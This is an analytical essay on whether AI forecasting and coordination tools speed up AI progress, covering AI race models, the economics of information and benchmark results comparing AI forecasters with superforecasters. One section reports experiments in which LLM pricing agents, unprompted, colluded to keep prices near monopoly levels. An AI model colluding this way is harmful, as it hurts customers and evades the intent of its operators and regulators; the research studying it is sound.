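Suppose that each extra month before powerful AI lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and that having a certain tool a year early lowers it by 0.5 points. The tool is then worth building early if it brings powerful AI forward by less than five months. An AI negotiator with that benefit that moved the date by two days would add less than 0.01 points of risk. A research assistant with the same benefit that moved the date by eight months would add 0.8 points, which is more than it would remove. Someone who thought each extra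 month lowered the risk by 0.5 points would reject any such tool that moved the date by more than a month, but would still accept the negotiator. This fits Forethought's claim that, however much someone dislikes faster AI progress, some applications will probably be worth speeding up. Forethought also expects the balance to shift towards speeding up good applications over time, because going without them does more harm as AI drives more of what happens in the world.

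It is hard to know which tools have spillovers. Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for cases where developing one technology reliably leads to another, and he advises considering the second before pursuing the first. His example was the detailed simulation of human brains, which some people thought was a safer route to machine intelligence. Research towards it might first produce a cruder, brain-inspired AI that was more dangerous than either a simulated brain or an AI not modelled on the brain.

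Some work that would improve AI forecasting could also speed up AI development in general. Finnveden would like to test long-range forecasting on models that have seen nothing from recent decades, or even recent centuries. So little text survives from earlier periods that developers would have to train such models mostly on synthetic data (text written by other models). He recommends against working on how to do that, because it would be so useful for AI capabilities in general. Forethought's advice on collecting data raises a similar problem. It suggests that people who want to automate a type of research could record researchers' internal discussions. Such recordings might contribute a lot to AI development if the researchers work on machine learning, though probably little if they are historians.

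Where people build the tools also matters. Finnveden wants some forecasting projects to start inside frontier developers, so that the developers' decision-makers get good advice and the projects can use unreleased models. A frontier developer may be the best place to prevent a mistake, but building the tools there also gives capabilities researchers easy access to every new technique.

### How long a head start lasts

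All of this assumes that deliberate effort affects when a tool arrives. In its second appendix, Forethought doubts that the effect will usually be large or lasting. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If a charity pays for a tool that a company would have built anyway, the company may build something else. Later, automation may let anybody reproduce the charity's work at almost no cost. The work may also become obsolete, as older translation software did when deep learning arrived.

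Finnveden raises a related problem that AI researchers call the bitter lesson. Methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge, so a forecaster with carefully written rules may forecast less accurately than next year's general model. He would rather work on things that improve as computing gets cheaper, such as having AI systems write many forecasting questions and later look up the answers. He would leave general improvements, such as making AI better at long tasks, to the companies that already have huge incentives to make them.

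Vaintrob replies that a short lead can still be valuable. If AI is advancing fast enough, getting the next big improvement to treaty-negotiation tools a month early, during a crisis, could matter a great deal. She also thinks that AI models often have the necessary abilities months before anyone turns them into a usable product, which leaves room for outsiders to help. By her account, a study from about 2023 by the research group Epoch AI found that better prompting, fine-tuning and surrounding software could do as much for a model as 5 to 30 times more computing power in its initial training.

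That makes a head start easy to gain but doesn't ensure that it lasts. Forethought suggests looking for tools that the market neglects, work that people cannot easily automate, and general assets such as high-quality datasets. By these standards, forecasting is a poor choice, since Forethought thinks investors are probably already interested in it. A treaty monitor that mainly benefits the public is a better choice.

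Market forces also weaken the objection that the tools speed up AI. If a company would have released the same research assistant nine months later, a charity that builds it now is responsible for only nine months of its spillovers and benefits. Bostrom noticed that scientists apply this kind of reasoning selectively in debates about research funding. They often argue that cutting their funding is futile because someone else will do the work, but hardly ever that increasing it is futile for the same reason.

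However, benefits and spillovers may fade at different rates. A negotiator may get almost all of the benefit during one crisis, so nine months could be worth nearly as much as ten years. A new training method may keep helping AI developers long after competitors have copied the product it was invented for.

### Whether developers would also become more careful

Supporters of AI forecasting think better tools are unlikely, overall, to help AI developers build faster without also helping them make wiser choices. For that to happen, developers would have to become much better at building AI without becoming much better at making it safe, even though safety is in their own interest. Governments, other industries and anyone else who might restrain developers would also have to fail to benefit from the tools. The supporters concede that the outcome could be very bad if developers adopted the tools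 much faster than anyone else and the tools did not help or persuade them to make AI safe.

The reply can fail even if nobody's judgment gets worse. A developer might test changes to its training methods, of which one in five works, so that each success takes five trials on average. If a forecasting tool that learns from the company's past experiments picks changes of which two in five work, each success takes two and a half trials on average. If the pace of trials limits progress, the company then improves its models twice as fast.

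The company's safety researchers use the tool too. It has no past cases to learn from when they ask which safeguards would hold against a model more capable than any yet built, but it helps with smaller tasks and makes their work 30% faster. Because the company now reaches each level of capability in half the time, they have done only 1.3/2, or 65%, of the safety research they would have done by that level without the tool. The executives see an accurate forecast that the next model carries a 5% risk of disaster, but they go ahead because they expect a rival to do so if they don't. A regulator buys the same tool but cannot see the company's unpublished experiments, and its new rules take just as long to pass as before.

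In this story the developer gets better at safety, as the reply predicts, but its capabilities improve faster. How well real models predict the results of experiments has to be measured, but Finnveden's point about feedback suggests that capabilities would improve faster in practice too. He also expects frontier developers to have a big advantage in building such tools. The reply is stronger for dangers that show up early and cost the developer money, such as a product that gives customers bad medical advice. A company could learn to predict those from experience, and would want to avoid them even if its rivals did not.

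### Cheap tools and slow trust

If automated research makes epistemic tools quick to build, the case for building them now needs a further argument. According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, the main constraint in 2024 was the quality of the underlying models, but by 2026 it was increasingly whether anyone had made the effort to turn those models into good tools. Forethought expects that once AI can do most of that work, the main constraints will be computing power, ways to check the answers, and people's willingness to adopt and trust the tools.

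This suggests that the worry about acceleration applies only for a limited time. Once AI systems do most AI research, one more forecasting tool will probably add little to the pace. Waiting until then would avoid most of the spillovers, but decision-makers might then face the hardest questions about AI without good tools, or with tools they had no reason to trust. So Forethought thinks it may be crucial to invest before the tools become trivially cheap.

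More computing power cannot easily shorten the time it takes to build trust in a forecaster. A forecaster that first answers one-year questions in January 2027 will have no scored answers to them until January 2028. Researchers can partly avoid this wait by giving a model only information from before a certain date and asking about later events, but web pages edited after that date may reveal the answers. One remedy is to train models on text in chronological order, but a developer has to choose this before an expensive training run begins. Neither method works well for experiments on how people respond to AI advice, because the participants already know what happened. Finnveden therefore thinks that such experiments may have to start soon.

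Starting early also risks locking in trust in a mediocre tool. Forethought doubts that holding back would help, because some tool will be first anyway, and if the people who worry about misplaced trust stay out, someone less careful will build it. It wants outsiders to be able to inspect how the tools work and measure how they behave, so that people can use evidence to settle disputes over which ones deserve trust.

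Much of this early work, such as trials with officials and dated records of forecasts, can use existing models, so it need not bring powerful AI sooner. Public benchmarks are less clear-cut. Finnveden likes them partly because they encourage developers to try to beat them, but some of what developers learn from this may make their models more capable in general.

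## Models of races and markets in which better information does harm

Accurate information can leave people worse off even when nobody misuses it. Two rivals who learn that they are almost level may both take more risks, and a trader who learns next week's news today may profit entirely at other people's expense. Economists and AI researchers have modelled such cases, which are relevant here because every developer could use a good AI forecaster to learn how far its competitors have got, or every trader could use one to learn what is about to happen.

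### A race between teams that know each other's strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

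A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others do.

The result depends on whether the teams know every team's capability, only their own, or not even their own. The paper describes the last case as close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

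Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It would then win, with an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The follower therefore holds back as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so, as the paper also finds, its safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Reducing enmity to 0.5 raises its safety to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40%.

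A team that knows only its own capability cannot respond to the gap, so in a two-team race it chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1 + e, again up to 1. With enmity of 1 and two strong teams, whose capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7, the stronger team chooses safety of 0.9 if each knows only its own capability, and it wins with a 10% risk of disaster. If they can see each other's capabilities, the stronger team bases its safety level on its lead of only 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%. But if the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the risk is 55% under secrecy and only 20% under openness, because the weaker team can see that it cannot catch up.

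The overall risk averages over all the capabilities that the teams might have. The paper's formulas give these figures for two teams:

| Enmity and range of capabilities | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

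When capabilities vary widely, skill matters much more than skimping on precautions, and the risk falls. It falls faster if teams know only their own capability, because then a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If teams know both capabilities, the race is dangerous whenever the two are close, which is more likely than both being weak. In the bottom row, where enmity is lower and skill matters little, the race is safer when teams share information about capabilities than when they keep it private. Learning about rivals therefore does not always do harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Total ignorance is always the safest condition, but developers with any idea of their own progress are no longer in it.

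The number of teams can have a larger effect on risk than what the teams know. With five teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities from 0 to 2, the three risks rise to 60%, 67% and 67%. The paper recommends encouraging teams to merge, building trust and sharing discoveries, and it warns that secrecy can hinder trust. Coordination tools might help with all three recommendations.

### Races that luck can decide

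In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. They study two states racing for a dangerous military technology, and give a state with score k₁ the following chance of beating one with score k₂:

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. When m is 0, the winner is decided by luck alone. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model. Suppose two states have equal scores and one lowers its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52% if m is 1, to 65% if m is 6, and to 88% if m is 20.

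When capabilities are made public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut corners to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the danger from close races outweighs the benefit only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck plays little part in who wins. In their main simulation, with capabilities up to 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, disclosure lowers the risk when m, the measure of decisiveness, is below about 6 and raises it above that. When luck plays a large part, lowering safety gains a state little. Rivals who can see that they are level then quickly become more careful, while states that cannot see each other's capabilities change their behaviour much less.

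The range of capabilities matters as well as luck. When the higher score is certain to win, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 49.5% with or without disclosure, for the same enmity and range of capabilities. Disclosure is clearly worse in that extreme case only if capabilities vary more widely.

A forecasting tool could also make a race more decisive without revealing anything about rivals. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to predict accurately how long the work would take, and it invested heavily in the project. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as the race becoming more decisive (a rise in m). A tool that predicted which experiments would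 succeed would likewise reduce the role of luck in research, which in their model usually makes a race more dangerous. A tool that showed that progress was less certain than the hype suggested would have the opposite effect.

Their other historical cases point both ways. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information would probably have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, correctly showed that the space race was close, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases make both effects plausible, but they were picked to illustrate the model, and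 the space race is better evidence of haste than of danger.

### Foreknowledge and discovery

Markets can reward information far beyond its value to society. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge means knowing early what everyone will eventually know, such as tomorrow's weather. Discovery means finding something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as an alloy that makes cheap nuclear fusion possible.

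Suppose a contract trading at $40 pays $100 if a certain port closes next month and nothing otherwise. A trader buys a forecast for $500, learns that the port is certain to close, and buys 50 contracts for $2,000. The contracts pay $5,000, so the trader gains $3,000, or $2,500 after paying for the forecast, and the sellers lose $3,000. The forecast does not affect whether the port closes, so the trader and sellers together have spent $500 just to find out early. If six traders each bought the forecast and split the same $3,000 gain, they would spend all of it on forecasts.

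Foreknowledge has social value when somebody can use it. If a shipping company could save $20,000 by sending a cargo elsewhere, publishing the forecast in time would benefit society by $19,500 after subtracting the forecast's $500 cost. The trader has no reason to publish it before buying the contracts, but has a good reason to do so afterwards, because the news will raise their price. Hirshleifer recognised that speculation can spread information in this way. Jaffe and Rubinstein, in *The Value of Information in Impersonal and Personal Markets*, accept much of his argument about producing new information, but reply that spreading existing private information benefits society as well as its owner.

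Discovery gives people new options, so it can be valuable even if nobody learns of it early. But discoverers can also speculate on how their discoveries will change prices. Eli Whitney, who invented the cotton gin, spent years trying to enforce his patent when he might have bet on the price of land suitable for cotton. Hirshleifer concluded that profits from such speculation could be larger or smaller than the reward needed to encourage invention.

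The same distinction applies to what AI tools produce. A forecast of next week's unemployment figures, sold to a hedge fund, is almost pure foreknowledge, since the figures will come out anyway. A research assistant that finds an unknown flaw in a safeguard has made a discovery. A forecast that a planned AI model will help people build weapons is also foreknowledge, but it could be extremely valuable if the developer hears it in time to change the model. A trader can profit from an hour's warning, while a legislature may need two years, so forecasters that are reliable only over short periods will help traders more than lawmakers, even if both can afford them.

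Public forecasts can also do harm if they arrive before people have insured themselves. For example, one farmer's land might yield 100 tons of grain in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while another's does the reverse. Before the season, both would agree to share so that each was sure of 50 tons. If a perfect weather forecast comes out before they agree, the farmer expecting 100 tons has no selfish reason to share, and the other gets nothing. Hirshleifer showed that cautious people in this position would pay an expert to keep quiet. The forecast does no harm if it comes out after they have agreed.

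*(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices* (Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, 2026) shows that traders may buy too much information or too little. Traders who act on what they know make prices more informative for everyone, but they do this too little because they are not paid for it. Errors in their information also move prices and misallocate assets, and traders ignore this harm to others. These errors are partly shared in the model because traders rely on common sources. If many traders used the same AI forecaster, they would share its errors too. Taxing every trade works poorly as a remedy in the model and can leave people worse off than no tax.

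### Pricing agents that avoid competing

Better coordination can also hurt outsiders, as when a cartel raises prices for its customers. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would collude on prices without being told to. They simulated a market with two firms, each with its own pricing agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4. In each of 300 rounds, both agents set a price and then saw both prices and their own sales and profit. Each could leave notes for itself but could not communicate with the other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

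Each unit cost 1 to make. Firms that competed in the usual way would have charged 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Agents told that undercutting a competitor usually sells more still charged about 1.69 on average over the last 50 rounds. Agents warned against doing anything to undermine profitability charged even more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and made profits close to a monopolist's.

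The agents' notes suggested that they were trying to avoid price wars. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, while inserting a plan to undercut the other firm lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small compared with the gap of more than 0.2 between 1.69 and the competitive price, so avoiding price wars probably explains only part of that gap.

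The problem has persisted with more capable models. In February 2026 the same researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, about 22% above the competitive level.

Sellers with equal access to information may find it easier to keep prices high. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran experiments with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two similar agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase was only 7% when one agent had less access to its competitor's past prices, and 10% when one aimed only for short-term profit. An agent cannot respond to a rival's price cut by cutting its own prices unless it detects the cut. Giving every business the same market data would make access fairer among sellers, but it could also raise prices for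 their customers.

Having more sellers does not reliably protect customers. Keppo and colleagues found that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested the cheapest models from four companies and found strong collusion in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would make compared with competing firms. Sellers using Gemini captured 72% and those using DeepSeek 24%. Sellers using GPT captured none, but only because they raised prices above the monopoly level and lost too many sales.

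Mixing models did not reliably help customers either. Lee compared markets in which all sellers used one model with markets that mixed two or four, ran each combination 20 times, and found no significant difference overall. Markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than single-model markets of the models they mixed, because Gemini started with high prices and the others followed. Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less. A regulator who looked for the firm that profited most could therefore miss the one that had raised prices.

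Researchers disagree about whether it is enough to tell agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues report that a newer model responded to such instructions. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied language-model firms that could divide markets among themselves. According to Lee's summary, a rule in the agents' instructions did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

All of these markets are simulations, with simple products and customers who follow a formula. Lee cites evidence from a real market, a study of older pricing software at German petrol stations. Profit margins rose where both stations in a local pair had adopted the software, but not where only one had. This fits the experiments in which similar agents colluded most easily. None of the simulated agents were coordination tools, and most could not talk to each other, so the experiments do not test the secret price-fixing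 that Forethought worries about.

### What the models leave out

The pricing agents could keep prices high because they interacted repeatedly and could see what their rivals had done. AI developers could use the same kind of information to keep an agreement to slow down, which would benefit outsiders. The race models of Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. leave out this possibility, because each side chooses its safety level only once and cannot make agreements. They also fix in advance who is racing and what everyone knows, so nobody can spy, bluff or choose to reveal a weakness.

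Other models add some of these possibilities. In *The IAEA Solution*, a state that is behind can agree not to pursue one technology if the leader shares other discoveries. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries can choose between racing and a moratorium. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a delay between when a company privately gains a capability and when its rivals can see it. A tool that shortened this delay could reveal that a race was close, but it could also reveal sooner that someone had broken an agreement.

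In most of these models, the people affected have little power. Customers in the pricing experiments have no AI assistants to find them better deals, and no new company can enter the market and undercut the sellers. The basic race models have no regulator or public that might use the same forecasts to stop a dangerous project. They also include no one who ignores a forecast because it is unwelcome, so they cannot help predict whether people will use forecasts.

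None of the models includes anyone who underestimates a technology's danger and could correct that mistake with better information. This omission matters most for comparing the models with Finnveden's argument about unforced errors. In the race models, every team knows exactly how much risk it adds by lowering its safety level, and may be uncertain only about how capable the teams are.

An extension of the two-team race shows what difference this makes. Suppose that the leader is ahead by 0.3, enmity is 0.5, and both teams think the risk of disaster is half what it really is. The follower is then more willing to skip precautions, and will try to overtake whenever the leader's safety is above 0.3. At 0.3 or below, the follower cannot overtake even with no precautions, so the leader chooses 0.3 and the true risk is 70%. If an AI forecaster convinced both teams of the real danger, the leader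 could raise its safety to 0.6, and the risk would fall to 40%. With enmity of 1, however, the risk would stay at 70%, because a follower that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster has nothing to lose by skipping precautions, however well it understands the danger.

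## Forecasting tournaments: how accurate AI forecasters are, and on which questions

In the race models, an AI forecaster could make developers more careful by showing them a danger they had underestimated, but only if its forecasts of such dangers are accurate. Tournaments provide the best evidence on accuracy, because entrants state their probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes. However, most tournament questions concern elections, prices and company announcements over the next few months, and skill at those may not carry over to forecasting the dangers of AI.

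### How an AI forecaster reaches its answer

The simplest AI forecasters are ordinary language models with a news search attached. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs dozens of them to compare models, and *FutureEval Spring Results* reprints their instructions. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be No and one way it could be Yes. According to the instructions, good forecasters favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". The program asks the model five times and submits a combination of the answers.

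Better systems forecast in stages. One question in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament was whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Given a question like this, the system made by the company Cassi AI first writes smaller questions, such as whether OpenAI has hired banks or how long similar companies took to file. It turns these into search queries, collects recent documents and discards any that are irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes these stages. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which draws on eleven Metaculus analyses and about eighty outside sources, cites a live test in which one system's Brier score became 3.6 times worse without search.

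Combining forecasts helps because errors partly cancel. Suppose one model says 60%, another says 80%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10, but the average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. An averaged forecast never has a worse Brier score than its members have on average. It can still be worse than the best member, and weak members make it less accurate. Wilson reports that in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, a team of the ten best bots came within 0.26 points of the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

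Many bot makers then correct a consistent bias in their bot's forecasts. If a bot's 80% forecasts come true 86% of the time, it is underconfident, and its forecasts should move further from 50%. The usual method, Platt scaling, converts a probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies this by one constant, adds another, and converts the result back into a probability. Bot makers fit the constants to the bot's past forecasts. If the multiplier is 1.3 and the added constant is zero, 80% becomes 86% and 50% stays the same. In a Metaculus analysis of yes-or-no questions, Platt scaling improved the bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016.

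A developer can also train the model itself. The forecasting company Mantic took gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and trained it with reinforcement learning on questions that had already resolved. The model reasons about a question and gives a probability. The probability is scored against the outcome, and training makes high-scoring reasoning more likely, so nobody has to grade the arguments. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the model's score on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025 rose from 38.6 to 45.8, matching Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On yes-or-no questions, this scale gives 0 for always saying 50% and 100 for being certain and right every time. The improvement is like going from always giving the actual outcome a 65% probability to always giving it 69%. Mantic's best combination added the trained model to three commercial ones, because its errors differed from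 theirs. These tests used past questions, and Mantic had not yet entered that combination in a live competition.

AI forecasting bots cost little to run. Among prizewinners in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, the top 15 spent about $1.40 per question and the lower-ranked half about $0.50. Seven of the top ten bot makers the following spring were hobbyists. On questions that anyone can research, accuracy seems to level off at a price almost anyone can pay, which is some evidence against Forethought's worry that rich users will buy ever better foresight. But these tournaments do not test what a million-dollar budget or a hedge fund's private data would add.

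### Level with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events. ForecastBench scores forecasters on an index equal to 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100.

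In autumn 2026, according to Harford, the typical superforecaster had an index of 68.9, the best AI forecasters 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. General models without special preparation scored a little over 61. A forecaster who always gave a 68.9% chance to what happened would also score 68.9, so the best human and AI forecasters are still far from certainty.

The institute announced in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters' accuracy. It calculated that if an AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time for Cassi's system, 16% and 15% for two entries from xAI, and 14% for Google DeepMind's. Gaps that chance would produce this often are no evidence that the superforecasters are better, but they don't prove that the two are equal either, because a noisy comparison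 can hide a real difference. The evidence was stronger for dataset questions alone, on which 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, and the institute acknowledges that its adjustment for difficulty becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally do best in teams that discuss and revise. It also argues that some market questions, such as whether July would be the warmest on record, are really dataset questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and it was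 still gathering human forecasts when Harford described the benchmark in October.

Metaculus already compares bots with professional forecasters live, in its FutureEval tournaments. Ten professionals answer some of the same questions as the bots, at about the same time. The professionals have three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus uses other questions to choose the ten best bots, then combines each team's forecasts into one. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team scores 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what happened.

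| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Equivalent bot forecast when the professionals say 50% | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% | No |

If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer one would appear about 94% of the time. The spring results on the 99 shared questions were compatible with anything from a lead of nearly five points for the professionals to one of more than two for the bots. Humans may therefore still have a modest advantage, but not one as large as in 2025.

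This largely answers the objection about the frozen baseline, because the professionals were making fresh forecasts and working together, and their lead still almost disappeared. Good Judgment cites Metaculus's statement that Metaculus professionals lead "by a large margin", but that described the tournaments up to mid-2025. Good Judgment can still point out that FutureEval scores each forecast only once, when the question closes, so it does not reward people who revise well. Individual professionals also remain hard to beat. Nine out of ten finished above every bot in spring 2026, and four did so in summer.

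The Metaculus Cup, an open competition with about fifty questions a season, supports the same conclusion. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans came first and second in the spring 2026 Cup and Preseen's bot came third. On 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup, and bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, regards such results as more like exhibition matches than strict tests. That seems right, because with so few questions and so many entrants, someone could easily finish first by luck.

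### Forecasting or reading the market

On ForecastBench's market questions, entrants can see the probability on a prediction market or forecasting platform from ten days before their forecast is due. Good Judgment suspects that the best systems may, in effect, just be copying this number. It notes that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the probabilities it was given.

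Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested this by comparing 527 sets of forecasts with the prices. In 442 of them, the forecasts were significantly worse than the price the forecaster had seen. Repeating the price would have earned an index of 70.9. The benchmark's own test models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they did not, which is hardly better than always forecasting 50%. But those models had no access to news, so their scores are weak evidence about systems that do their own research.

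Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters scored well above the market price, with indexes of about 76.6 and 75.6. Either result would be unlikely to arise by luck if it were the only one tested (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters). But a few of the 527 entries will look good by luck, and neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Dominus argues that these two do not need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is a fair argument for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, although only 57 of their market questions have resolved. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had topped the same leaderboard, where luck may have helped it.

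The superforecasters also had the market prices, and at least one wrote that they agreed with them. Using a market price is sensible when there is one. But a system that gets most of its accuracy from other people's prices would be much less useful on questions that have no market, such as whether a particular safeguard will hold.

Other evidence from Good Judgment suggests that superforecasters sometimes beat a market that AI has only matched. By its account, the Financial Times tested an AI forecaster on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, and the AI did no better than the market, whose prices it relied on heavily. In September 2025 the superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI's forecast fluctuated below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but a forecast of 100% beats one of 90% by only 0.01 on the Brier scale when the event happens.

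Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket on 16 US Senate races, counting Alaska as a Democratic win before its result was known. Iowa accounts for about two-fifths of the gap, because superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%. The comparison did not include an AI forecaster. The result is consistent with a small human advantage over the market, but 16 races are too few to establish one.

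### What would happen if

AI forecasters have a weaker record on conditional questions, such as what will happen if a law passes and what will happen if it does not. Someone deciding whether to pass the law wants to know both. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not entirely understand what a condition was. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experts Alexander met through the institute expect gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters in November 2026, and would not guess whether it was ahead of an average clever person. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts to their users.

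Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead readers about a policy's effect. Suppose there is an even chance that next year will bring public alarm about AI. Legislators pass a safety law 80% of the time in an alarming year and 20% of the time in a calm one. Without the law, the chance of a serious accident is 30% in an alarming year and 10% in a calm one. The law cuts these chances by a third, to 20% and about 6.7%. If the law passes, the year is probably an alarming one, and the chance of an accident is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 6.7% ≈ 17%. If it does not pass, the chance is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%. Both forecasts are correct, but comparing them makes the law look harmful, although it reduces the risk by a third in either kind of year.

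The legislators need a causal forecast, which compares worlds that differ only in whether the law passes. They could get one by asking for a separate forecast for each combination of background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a team of people, but an AI can forecast them all at extra cost. Alexander writes that at least one company tries something like this, though there are no studies of how well it works. The method will still go wrong if the forecaster leaves out a condition that matters, such as public alarm in this case.

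Causal forecasts are hard to check because history happens only once. The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what the decision caused. Forecasting a game is much easier than forecasting a country, but the experiment could show how much accuracy an AI loses from ordinary to conditional to causal questions.

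### Rare and distant events

Tournaments can hardly test forecasts of disasters. Suppose an AI forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 2% chance, and none of them happens. Even if 2% was right every time, there was a 13% chance that none would happen, so the result is only weak evidence that the forecasts were too high. Whether they were too high may matter a lot to a regulator, who could reject a project with a 2% chance of catastrophe but allow it if the chance were 0.02%.

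Tactics that help bots win tournaments may make them worse at forecasting small probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 38% of the winners in autumn 2025 limited how high or low their bots' forecasts could go, and that these winners tended to score better than the others. The limits probably help because one misread question, answered with near-certainty, can erase a season's gains. They are a reasonable precaution in a tournament, but a bot that never goes below 2% gives the same forecast for a one-in-fifty danger as for a one-in-a-million danger.

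AI accuracy on distant events is hard to measure because nobody yet has a long record of live AI forecasts to score. All of FutureEval's spring questions resolved between January and May 2026. Researchers can ask a model about old questions, but just telling it to pretend not to know the outcome works badly. One study in the same synthesis measured a 52% gap in Brier scores between models that were pretending and models that really did not know.

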